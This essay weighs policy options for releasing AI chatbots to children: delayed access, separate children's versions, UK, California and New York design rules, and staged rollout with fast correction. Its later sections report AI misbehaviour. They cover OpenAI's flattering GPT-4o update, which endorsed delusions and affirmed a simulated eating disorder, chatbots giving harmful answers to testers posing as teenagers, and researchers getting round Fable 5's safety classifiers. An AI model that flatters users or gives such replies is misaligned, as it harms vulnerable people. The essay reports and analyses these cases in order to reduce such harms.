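A child with an aggressive cancer may die during a 6.5-year delay, whereas a child who waits two years for an AI tutor usually still has a teacher and can make up at least some of the lost learning. The sick child also has less to lose from an experimental treatment, because the disease will probably cause severe harm without it. Most children who might use an AI companion are healthy, so any lasting damage would be harm they would otherwise have avoided.

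The drug rules tie timing to need for this reason, and by the same test, the right timing for a chatbot depends on its use. Early trials make sense for a reading tutor in a school without enough teachers, and for a tool that helps a child who cannot speak to communicate, since a year's delay would mean a year of missed conversation. Delaying a general chatbot that helps a well-taught pupil finish homework faster would do little harm.

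A teenager with no one to talk to might need simulated friendship as much as the Nigerian pupils needed extra English, but the tutoring trials did not test whether an AI companion makes a lonely child less lonely. Anyone who wants to give children companions without delay therefore has to argue from possible benefits, while Bernstein argues from possible harms. A trial in isolated teenagers would help settle the question, and a review board might approve it because the participants could benefit directly.

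### Exclusion without supervision or data

Opponents of waiting also argue that if children use adult products anyway, a formal exclusion mainly stops anyone from supervising them or recording what happens. This argument does not depend on how much children need the product.

In Clinical Research News' *Speeding Drug Development For Kids With Cancer* (2019), DuBois said that nobody systematically collects data on children's off-label use of new cancer drugs in a way that would help later patients. Children who take these drugs off-label therefore face the risks of an experiment, but doctors don't get the data a trial would produce.

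Children who get round an age limit are in one respect worse off than children who are prescribed drugs off-label, whose doctors know they are children. When a thirteen-year-old gives a false birth year, the company counts any harm they suffer as harm to an adult. Suppose an AI companion has a million users registered as adults, 5% of whom are really teenagers, and it harms 1% of the teenagers and none of the adults. Even if the company found all 500 cases, it would calculate a rate of 0.05% among adults and might reasonably think the product safe. With the correct ages, it would see that everyone harmed was a teenager and that the rate among teenagers was 1%, twenty times higher.

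Excluding children can still reduce harm under this argument, provided that enough of them stay out. Suppose 100 children would use a product if it were open to them, and using it secretly is twice as risky as using it with the company and their parents aware of their age. If an age limit keeps out 60 of them, the other 40 suffer as much harm as 80 open users would, so total harm falls. If it keeps out only 40, the other 60 suffer as much as 120 open users would, so total harm rises. In general, when secret use is k times as risky as open use, the limit reduces harm only if it keeps out more than 1 − 1/k of the children. At four times the risk, that is more than three-quarters.

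That calculation assumes the children who get around the limit are no more vulnerable than the rest. The Australian survey gives some reason to doubt this: children with a diagnosed mental health condition were more than twice as likely as children without a disability to have used a companion chatbot. If lonely or distressed children try hardest to get in, a limit that stops most children may still miss many of those it was meant to protect, and the company's records will list them as adults.

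## The case for giving children a different version at the same time

A company could also hold back some features from children instead of the whole product. It would launch a children's version on the same day as the adult one, perhaps with the maths tutor but without the simulated friend. Children would then have less reason to lie about their age, and the company would have a better idea of which users were children.

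Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed rules in 2019 for online services that children use. She said of the internet that "we shouldn't have to prevent our children from being able to use it" (WiredGov, *ICO launches consultation on Code of Practice to help protect children online*, 2019). Chatbots also have benefits worth keeping. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) mentions help with learning at any hour and a place to ask questions without fear of judgement.

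A separate children's version could be worth more than either launching the whole product to children or making them wait for it. In the worked example, the chatbot gave children a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and had a 10% chance of doing them permanent harm of 120. Suppose 8 of the 10 comes from tutoring and 2 from simulated friendship, and only the friendship can cause the harm. A children's version with only the tutoring is worth 8 + 8 = 16. If adult use is certain to reveal whether the friendship is harmful, the company can add it in period two if it is safe, which raises the total to 16 + 0.9 × 2 = 17.8. If the company instead launches the whole product to children and it proves harmful, the company withdraws it and children lose the second period's benefit, so this option is worth only 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 120) = 7. Making children wait until period two for the whole product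 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Removing the friend will rarely remove all the danger. Suppose the children's version still has a chance r of causing the same harm, and monitoring can't detect it. The company would then have no reason to withdraw the full product either, so children would use it for both periods and launching it would be worth 20 − 0.1 × 120 = 8. The children's version would be worth 16 − 120r, which is higher whenever r is below 6.7%, so giving up a fifth of the benefit is worthwhile if it removes more than a third of the risk. The children's version can be better than the full product and still do more harm than good. If the harm were 300 and r were 6%, it would be worth 16 − 18 = −2, and children should get neither product.

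### The UK Children's Code

Denham's proposal became the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, which took effect in 2021. It covers online services that under-18s are likely to access, even services intended for adults. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which Denham led, enforces it.

The code's 15 standards concern what companies do with children's data. Privacy settings must be high by default, for example, and location tracking must be off unless the company has a compelling reason to turn it on. A company may also have to restrict or remove some higher-risk features for children, according to the ICO's *The Children's code and children's online privacy*.

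To find out which features are risky, the company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks its use of data creates for children and of how to reduce them. The standard, which EdLaw reprints, requires the company to consider children's different ages, abilities and developmental needs. The ICO's *Age appropriate application* suggests five age bands:

- 0–5, before children can read or as they begin to
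- 6–9, the main primary-school years
- 10–12, the transition years
- 13–15, the early teens
- 16–17, approaching adulthood

A company can use slightly different bands if it can justify them, and it does not have to design for age groups that are unlikely to use its service. The ICO accepts that age is an imperfect guide to what an individual child needs. The bands are finer than a single cutoff at 13 or 18, but they are still labels in Luna's terms.

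Companies often don't know how old their users are. Under the code, the more risk a service poses to children, the more certain the company must be of its users' ages. A homework site that stores almost nothing might accept whatever age a user types in, while a service that builds detailed profiles would need better evidence. A company that isn't certain enough can reduce the risk, check ages more carefully or apply the standards to everyone. The last option gives basic protection even to children who claim to be adults.

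Serious breaches of data protection principles can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The ICO rates the top ten most popular mobile games*. Since February 2026, data protection law itself has required services to take account of children's need for greater protection if children are likely to use them, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

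For chatbots, the code's main weakness is that it regulates data. It can restrict what a company does with a lonely teenager's confessions, but it does little about how the chatbot replies. Posos Devrani noted in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (July 2026) that the code had not caught up with AI.

### What companies changed

Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, has tried to measure the effects of the code and related British and European laws. For *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) asked 50 companies what they had changed. He counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat between 2017 and 2024, with a peak of 42 in 2021, according to LSE's *Social media companies make significant child privacy and safety changes* (2024). About half were changes to default settings, such as making teenagers'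 accounts private. Companies also restricted targeted advertising to children. 5Rights Foundation's *Children and Screens on UK's Age Appropriate Design Code Impact* reports a separate count of 91 changes, based on company announcements.

Changes peaked in 2021, the year the code took effect, which suggests that it made a real difference. But counting changes gives a private-by-default account the same weight as a new help page, and the evidence came largely from the companies themselves.

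5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) reports that Wood's second study found 108 changes across 70 platforms, including AI chatbots, between 2024 and 2026, though only five platforms answered his requests for information. At the four largest companies, parental controls and other optional tools had overtaken default settings as the main type of change, while defaults were still the main type on the other platforms. Unlike a default, a parental control protects a child only if a parent finds it and turns it on. Posos Devrani's more charitable explanation for the shift is that the four companies had already changed their defaults.

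Neither count measures whether children came to less harm. The ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) reported that recent improvements had affected more than three million children, but that figure doesn't show how many were safer. In *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, the charity 5Rights Foundation concludes from Wood's evidence that children's safety had not yet improved significantly.

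*On the conformance of Android applications with children's data protection regulations* (2023) examined 69 apps for young children and found six that appeared to request location access by default. Three were communication apps, which might have had a good reason to do so. The other three may have broken the ICO's guidance.

Wood now wants independent testing and certification, and wants Ofcom to approve high-risk features before children get them. This is close to Bernstein's proposal, except that a company could release the rest of the product while it waited for approval.

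### A design code for AI

The 5Rights Foundation, a British children's charity, published its *Children & AI Design Code* in March 2025. The charity's founder, Baroness Kidron, had helped create the Children's Code. The new code is voluntary and covers nine stages, from planning an AI system to retiring it.

Suppose a company wants to build a reading tutor. In the preparation stage, it puts a senior executive in charge and recruits experts, including one in child development. It then writes down exactly what the tutor is for and considers whether a simpler technology would do the job with less risk. In the data stage, it checks that the training data suit children of different ages and backgrounds.

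During development, the company tests the tutor for risks and changes the design to reduce them. It might turn off a feature for younger children, add human oversight or stop the tutor from using a childlike voice. 5Rights suggests using simulated children for some tests, so that no real child is harmed. If serious risks remain, the company may have to delay or cancel the launch.

Before deployment, the company's leaders review a report that lists any unresolved risks and disagreements. If the company starts with a limited test release, they must review the tutor again before its full release. After launch, the company monitors the tutor, publishes information about its effects and gives children an easy way to complain. When the company retires the tutor, it should give children notice and help them move to something else. If losing the tutor would hurt some children, the company can consider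 keeping an old version running, provided that version still meets the code.

The code does not assume that the youngest children always face the greatest risk. Fifteen-year-olds may be in more danger than five-year-olds because they use more products, often without an adult nearby. Opening a chatbot to older teenagers first is therefore not always the cautious choice.

5Rights also describes how the risks change with age. Children aged 3 to 5 tend to believe what they see, so they might believe a talking toy that says it is sad. At 6 to 9, they may not question information from a friendly chatbot. At 10 to 12, they are especially responsive to rewards such as likes and gifts. Teenagers aged 13 to 15 may trust a chatbot friend that makes their negative feelings worse. At 16 and 17, their technical skills may be ahead of their ability to handle complicated relationships.

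Children of different ages may therefore need different versions. For the youngest, a University of Cambridge study recommended limiting AI toys' ability to affirm friendship, according to MLex's *AI toys need regulation, new safety kitemarks, systemic impact study urges* (2026). A fifteen-year-old is less likely to mistake a toy for a friend but might need more protection from a chatbot that reinforces despair.

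Even a version for one age band will not suit everyone in it. 5Rights points out that some sixteen-year-olds are much less mature than most, and that a company's response may depend on how many of them it reaches. If 5% are much less mature, a product with 200 sixteen-year-old users reaches about 10 of them, while one with 20 million reaches about a million.

The code also covers systems that children never use themselves, such as software that predicts pupils' academic potential for a school. A pupil cannot switch to a safer version of that software, so the school or its supplier has to make it fair. If a company cannot meet the code, 5Rights requires it to narrow the system so that it no longer affects children, or not to build the system. But the company's leaders make the final decision, and because the code is voluntary, no regulator can overrule them.

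### California's design code in court

California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Like the British code, it covers services that under-18s are likely to access. Companies could pay up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect, and the courts have blocked all or part of it since 2023.

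NetChoice mainly objects that the law regulates speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. When a law treats speech differently because of its content, the government must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. To tell whether the California law covers it, a company may have to consider whether its service contains games, cartoons or celebrities that appeal to children. NetChoice argues that this makes the whole law depend on content.

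California replied that the definition only identifies which businesses the law covers and does not regulate what they publish. Children can also use taxi, ticketing and payment apps, whose main business isn't publishing. The law covers a business that meets any of six tests. Two of them depend on how many users are children, which a company can often determine from its existing data.

A federal district judge accepted NetChoice's argument in March 2025 and blocked the entire law. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed much of that decision. NetChoice had challenged the law as a whole rather than its use against a particular company, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. The court found that NetChoice had not collected the evidence to show this.

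| Part of the California law | Status after the March 2026 ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment of risks to children | Blocked since the first appeal | Likely violates the First Amendment |
| Estimating users' ages | Block lifted | NetChoice had not shown that the requirement was unconstitutional as a whole |
| Limits on using children's data | Still blocked | Wording too vague |
| Ban on manipulative designs, known as dark patterns | Still blocked | Wording too vague |
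| Ninety days for companies to correct violations | Blocked since the first appeal | Tied to the blocked risk assessment |

The appeals court sent the case back to the district court, which must consider whether the rest of the law can stand without the 90-day correction period. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warned that the law might remain unenforced for some time, because California had agreed to a temporary pause during an earlier challenge.

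Losing the risk assessment matters most for this approach because companies use the assessment to work out what to change for children. NetChoice argued that the requirement forced companies to speak and made them act as censors. The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the 2024 decision to block the requirement, but distinguished rules about harmful content from rules about privacy (ACLU of Northern California, *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*). A state could probably require a company to delete a child's messages more easily than to judge which messages are harmful.

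The vague wording looks easier to fix. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law in court, says in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could remove phrases such as "best interest of children" and keep the substance of the rules. It says newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already omit the vague terms.

In August 2026 a judge declined to block another California law that targets features, this one restricting personalised feeds for minors. The judge ruled that such feeds are not free speech because they mirror users' own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That reasoning may not extend far into chatbots, because a chatbot writes sentences, while a feed only orders other people's posts. A law that bars a chatbot from offering opinions looks more like a restriction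 on content.

### New York's twelve features

A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will test this distinction. S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bars companies from giving minors twelve features that lawmakers consider unsafe. Bernstein treats the bill as a recall, but it also fits the case for a separate version, because companies can keep serving minors once they remove those features.

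The law covers far more than apps that people buy for companionship. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive replies. This would include ChatGPT and most AI tutors. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. Lawmakers later renamed the category but kept almost the same definition. The law exempts customer service, internal business systems, and tools that only provide efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance and cannot discuss anything else.

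Companies cannot avoid the law by not asking about age. They may provide the barred features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until then, adults get the same restricted version as minors. A company can take a user's word that they are under 18, but it needs better evidence that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

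The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify whether a violation is a single reply, a conversation or a user. If a court counted users, a company that gave a barred feature to 1,000 minors could owe $25 million.

The law treats the twelve features alike, but the harms they might cause differ in how permanent they are and how soon they appear. The last two columns are rough judgements, because there is little direct evidence on many of these harms.

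| Barred feature | Main concern | Can the child recover? | How soon would the harm appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting it is human, alive or has emotions | Attachment based on a false belief | Uncertain | Months or years |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | Dependence, or misplaced trust in advice | Often from bad advice; uncertain for dependence | Days for advice, months for dependence |
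| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Pressure to agree or keep talking | Usually | Weeks or months |
| Flattering the user | Less practice at handling disagreement | Uncertain | Years |
| Asking about emotions unprompted | Dependence and oversharing | Uncertain | Months |
| Using personal or health information from over twelve hours ago or an earlier session | Stronger attachment and loss of privacy | Not fully, if the information leaks | Quickly for some leaks, slowly for attachment |
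| Misleading minors about being a machine | False belief | Usually, once someone explains | Days or weeks |
| Other companionship or deceptive features that the attorney general identifies | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse | Injury or death | Often not | Hours to months |
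| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Missed treatment and lost friendships | Sometimes not | Hours in a crisis, otherwise months or years |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety limits | Any harm the limits should prevent | Depends on the harm | Hours to years |
| Producing or facilitating sexually explicit material or child abuse material | Sexual exploitation | Often only partly | Immediately or years later |

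A chatbot that tells a suicidal teenager how to kill themselves could cause a death that night. Testers can check for this by posing as teenagers, before anyone gets hurt. Children also lose nothing of value if the chatbot withholds such instructions. The case for barring these instructions is therefore very strong.

Flattery is also easy to find in a transcript, but a transcript doesn't show whether two years of it would leave a teenager less able to handle criticism. New York is restricting flattery and simulated friendship before anyone has settled this question. In the worked example, this is like launching the tutor first and adding the friend only if it proves safe. But the lawmakers did not set up a trial to find out, so they may learn little in the meantime.

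Some of the rules could also make a tutor worse. A dyslexic pupil might have to explain their reading difficulty at every session, because the tutor could not use personal information from earlier ones. The rules might also treat a chatbot that calls itself the pupil's tutor as claiming a professional relationship, and one that calls an essay interesting as giving a personal opinion. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said it was unclear where ordinary conversation ended and prohibited behaviour began.

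A company that found the rules too difficult to follow could refuse to serve minors, since the law does not require anyone to make a version for them. As with medical devices, the cheapest way to comply may be to label the product as unsuitable for children.

Gluck contrasts New York's list with a 2026 California chatbot law, which bars emotional manipulation and also requires safety assessments, testing and independent audits. The law firm CMS (2026) reports that the UK government plans to make general chatbots restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s.

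### Companies' versions and whether they work

OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, with its study tools and tighter limits on sensitive topics, is close to what supporters of this approach want, but it arrived years after the adult product instead of alongside it.

Evidence on whether companies' safeguards work is limited. In Wood's second study, 5Rights found "patchy and incomplete protections" for children who use AI chatbots and a general lack of independent testing. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) adds that gaps in regulation often leave AI companies to set their own standards. Wood thought new American state laws and lawsuits over children's suicides might have prompted some recent safety changes. A company that responds to a lawsuit will probably first fix the danger that led to it, and may leave harms that develop more slowly for later.

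An Australian eSafety report found that popular companion chatbots were failing to protect children from sexually explicit content, according to AllMind AI's *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk*.

Testers could compare a teenage version with the adult one by sending both the same dangerous questions. The researchers who posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds in 2025 used a similar method on ordinary ChatGPT. If the adult version gave harmful answers to 20% of the questions and the teenage version to 2%, that would be a large improvement. But a teenager who asked 50 such questions would still have a 64% chance of at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming the failures were independent. The teenagers who ask the most are likely to be those in the most trouble, so an average failure rate would understate the danger to them.

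Tests like this can show that the chatbot behaves differently, but not that teenagers are better off. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to follow teenagers who use each version. They could start with adults or older teenagers, randomly turning off memory or emotional questions for some of them and measuring how much time they spend with friends. If turning off memory made no difference, a company could restore it in its tutoring chatbots.

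### Harms that no single feature causes

Some harms may come from a combination of features. Memory of past conversations, constant availability, and a warm, agreeable manner might each be harmless alone, but a teenager whose chatbot has all three might stop confiding in friends. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026) attributes emotional and relational harms to complex interactions between people and machines, and links the risks especially to sustained use.

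Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impractical. Twelve features that a company can turn on or off make 66 pairs and 4,096 possible versions of the product. Researchers could study the pairs that seem most dangerous, such as memory with flattery, but they might not guess the right ones. New York's attorney general can add features to the barred list, but only features that simulate companionship or mislead minors.

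Harm can also depend on the amount of use. Ten minutes of reassurance after a bad day at school might help a child, while four hours every night might replace sleep and time with friends, even if every reply is sensible. A limit on hours addresses this better than a list of barred features. The UK government plans mandatory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). But these breaks would not account for a child's total use across products, so a child could spend a break from one chatbot using another.

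The most awkward case is when a feature everyone wants to keep causes the harm. A twelve-year-old may never learn to write if a chatbot drafts every essay, but homework help is the most common reason British children give for using chatbots. None of New York's twelve features clearly covers this. A company could redesign the chatbot to give hints instead of finished essays, as Khanmigo does in maths, but it would still need to check that pupils were learning to write.

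The company could test the children's version as a whole. Some schools would get it while others continued as before, and researchers would compare the pupils' unaided writing after a year or two. They could detect harm without knowing which combination of features caused it. Review boards would find such a trial easier to approve than one of simulated friendship, because the tutor might directly benefit the pupils and the company would already have removed the tutor's most dangerous features.

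## The case for wide release with fast correction

A trial in schools takes a year or two, and a company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times before the results arrive. Supporters of wide release would rather release each version, watch for faults and correct them within days. They argue that people use a product in ways no tester thinks of, so even a careful trial misses some problems.

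Software engineers accept that testing won't catch every defect. Google's guide for engineers, *Canarying Releases*, warns that some defects will reach users because test conditions never match real ones exactly. Chatbots are harder to test than most software, because people can ask them anything and the same question can get different answers. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that long relationships between people and chatbots can develop in unexpected ways. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI had taken account of how people interact with it.

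One example of learning from use comes from medicine. Reports to a US database helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A trial can easily be too small to show such a rare side effect. Males aged 12 to 17 were the most affected, and the finding led to a warning and a new dosage recommendation for them.

### Gradual rollout

Wide release can be gradual. Software companies often give an update to a small random share of users, compare them with users who still have the old version, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Google calls the small group a canary.

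Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system they designed at Uber. In their example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day and to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the next four. Before the rollout starts, engineers decide how large a fault they want to detect, such as a 2% fall in successful logins. If a measure becomes significantly worse than in the control group, the system alerts them. They can then turn the feature off for everyone or let the system do so.

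Checking the results continuously increases the risk of false alarms. If an engineer ran an ordinary test every hour for a week, chance alone would often make at least one of the 168 results look like a fault. Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check. In their simulations, the chance of any false alarm during the week stayed below 5% after they accounted for similarity between visits by the same person.

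Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes how app makers can release an update more slowly, over seven days. The update reaches a random 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day and all of them on the seventh, and the maker can pause the release for up to 30 days. Apple doesn't tell users they are part of a phased release, and anyone can download the update early.

Engineers at the navigation app Waze estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). But the typical incident is a crash or a failed request, which appears within minutes, leaves an automatic record and stops when engineers restore the old version. Few of the harms people fear for children have all three properties.

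### From GPT-2 to Fable 5

AI companies also release models in stages, but mostly because they fear malicious use. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It therefore released four versions of the model, from smallest to largest.

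| Released in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It feared misuse but was unsure how to describe the risk |
| May | 355 million | Talk of misuse on public forums had declined |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Bigger models were no longer much more convincing, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

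The delays produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI was more willing to release the largest model because the last increase was small. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of that model's texts, though it did not consider this accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI could monitor amateurs on public forums, but not governments or skilled criminals.

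OpenAI set no threshold for stopping the release. In August it said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the final version. It also could not have reversed a release, because people could download the models and keep them. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered the delay a sensible precaution, while others considered it a publicity stunt.

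Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, later placed staged release among six levels of access:

- fully closed, where only the developer can use the system
- gradual or staged, where access opens in steps over a planned period
- hosted, where people use the model through the company's own website or app
- cloud-based, where outside programmers connect their software to a model on the company's servers
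- downloadable, where people can run their own copy but the company withholds some components, such as the training data
- fully open, where everything is available

Greater openness lets more outsiders study a system but makes misuse harder to control. A company that hosts its model can cut off a user or restore an older version, which makes fast correction possible for ChatGPT, as it never was for GPT-2. Solaiman found no standard interval between stages of release, although serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022, someone leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access.

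In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave organisations access to a new model in stages, based on trust. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) limited the model to partners such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

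In that 2 June announcement, Anthropic also wrote that no AI developer that it knew of, including itself, had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it judged the safeguards strong enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this was less than three months after the company restricted the first Mythos-level model.

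Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only trusted partners received Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that requests were passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Three days after the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards, and it ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for verified security professionals.

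At each stage, Anthropic considered how far it could trust users and what they might do to others. It gave priority to organisations that many people depend on, but those people were not the users. Apart from the minimum age of 18 in Claude's terms, Anthropic did not take into account what the model might do to the person using it when deciding the order of release.

### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to correct an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were using, because the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

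According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the rollout began, and the full reversal was complete after about five.

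Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on standard sets of questions, checked its answers on dangerous topics, asked experts to talk to it and gave it to a small number of users. The results of the standard tests generally looked good, and the users liked the model. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI decided the good results outweighed the experts' impressions.

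The fault probably came from several changes that had each looked helpful on its own. One was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

A larger trial would not have helped, because it would have measured the same thing. People complain about crashes, but many enjoy flattery, so testing the update on ten times as many users might only have made OpenAI more confident. The company needed to measure how the flattery affected people, such as whether they made worse decisions.

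Users noticed the problem soon after the launch. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. Someone who really had one could have received the same reply.

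Supporters of wide release can fairly say that a few days of use revealed a fault OpenAI's tests had missed, and that OpenAI could correct it for every user faster than a drug company could replace every patient's tablets. But ChatGPT's flattery was unusually easy to notice because it increased suddenly and produced replies absurd enough to share. Users might never have complained if it had increased slightly each month for two years.

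### What a rollback cannot restore

Restoring the old model changes later replies but doesn't undo what people have already done because of earlier ones. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT on Saturday whether to stop taking his medication, and it praises his courage. By Tuesday the old version is back and would advise him to call his doctor, but he has missed three days of tablets, may be ill, and has no reason to ask again. If 200 million people used the faulty update and it led one in 100,000 of them to make an irreversible decision, 2,000 people would be in a similar position.

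Google makes a related exception in its guide. It estimates the damage from a faulty release by counting failed requests, but notes that this leaves out incidents such as data leaks. Unlike a failed request, which a user can repeat a minute later, a leaked medical record can't be made private again. If a chatbot encourages a quarrel between friends, the harm is somewhere in between, because they may or may not make up.

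Speed still matters, because a fault that lasts five days reaches fewer people than one that lasts five months, and affects each of them for less time. Fast correction helps most with harms that take long exposure to develop but show early signs. A sudden harm, such as the result of acting on one piece of bad advice, may be noticed early, but the damage is already done by then. A slow harm, such as losing practice at friendship, would do little damage in a few days, but the company is unlikely to notice it that soon.

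### Parents, safeguards and no bans

Two American think tanks have turned this approach into policy proposals. Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued in August 2026 that governments should deal with specific dangers and leave the rest to parents. Parents would mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and apps would have to check for this "child flag" before showing age-restricted content. Adults would not have to prove their age.

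Parents would also get simple controls over time, privacy, content and flattery. Ambrose wants chatbots to respond properly to children who talk about suicide, and therapists to help develop and review chatbots that offer mental-health care. On this view, bans would take support away from children who have little else. Ambrose notes that more than half of rural America is short of mental-health professionals, and cites a finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental-health advice.

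The libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar case about AI toys, some for children as young as three, in *AI and Health Care*. It argues that strict federal rules would slow innovation and lock today's ideas about childhood into law. It prefers voluntary standards, independent testing and pressure from customers. It also cites a long-term study in which preschoolers learned language better from a robot that behaved more like a friend. If that holds for chatbots, a children's version that tutors without acting like a friend may teach less well.

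Cato's example of correction is Kumma, a talking toy bear. After the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund reported that the bear would discuss sexual fetishes and explain how to light a match, its maker withdrew it. The market did respond, but someone could have found the fault by talking to the toy before any child owned one.

Parental controls also depend on parents knowing what their children use, and in the Australian survey fewer than half of the parents of companion-chatbot users knew. Ambrose's argument about flattery is weaker still. Ambrose cites a study showing that people prefer flattering models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that companies should combine affirming language with safe systems. OpenAI relied on users' preferences in April 2025 and had to withdraw the resulting update. An adult may be entitled to choose a flattering chatbot, but that choice is poor evidence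 that the flattery is harmless.

ITIF and Cato have a stronger case when they object to treating all chatbots alike. Ambrose also wants Congress to fund research on how AI companions affect children, and warns that acting without enough data could sacrifice real benefits. But without that data, nobody can promise parents that the products are safe.

### When the harm takes years

Fast correction can start only after someone notices a fault. In the earlier example of a harm that takes five years to appear, almost all the users had joined too recently for it to have appeared. Uber's five-day schedule would finish long before anyone could see such a harm.

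Supporters reasonably reply that tests before launch would not detect slow harms either. Solaiman considers it infeasible to wait for long-term evidence about powerful systems. By the time the evidence arrived, the tested model would have been replaced long ago and a generation of pupils would have missed its benefits. On this view, society learns about slow harms by letting people use the product and studying its users carefully, as it did with vaccines.

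The comparison with vaccines is weaker than it looks. Myocarditis usually appeared within days of a dose, and doctors could diagnose it and report it to an existing national database. A fourteen-year-old who gradually stops seeing friends has no diagnosis, and nobody has to report the case. Weidinger and colleagues themselves say that understanding the risks of long, personal use will require more long-term studies and proper monitoring after launch.

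Wide release can even take away evidence of a feature's effects, because it leaves no control group. On the last day of Uber's schedule, every user has the new feature. From then on, a company can only compare people before and after the launch, which Google calls risky because so much else changes over time. If teenagers became lonelier in the five years after a chatbot's launch, the chatbot might be responsible, but so might their phones or the economy.

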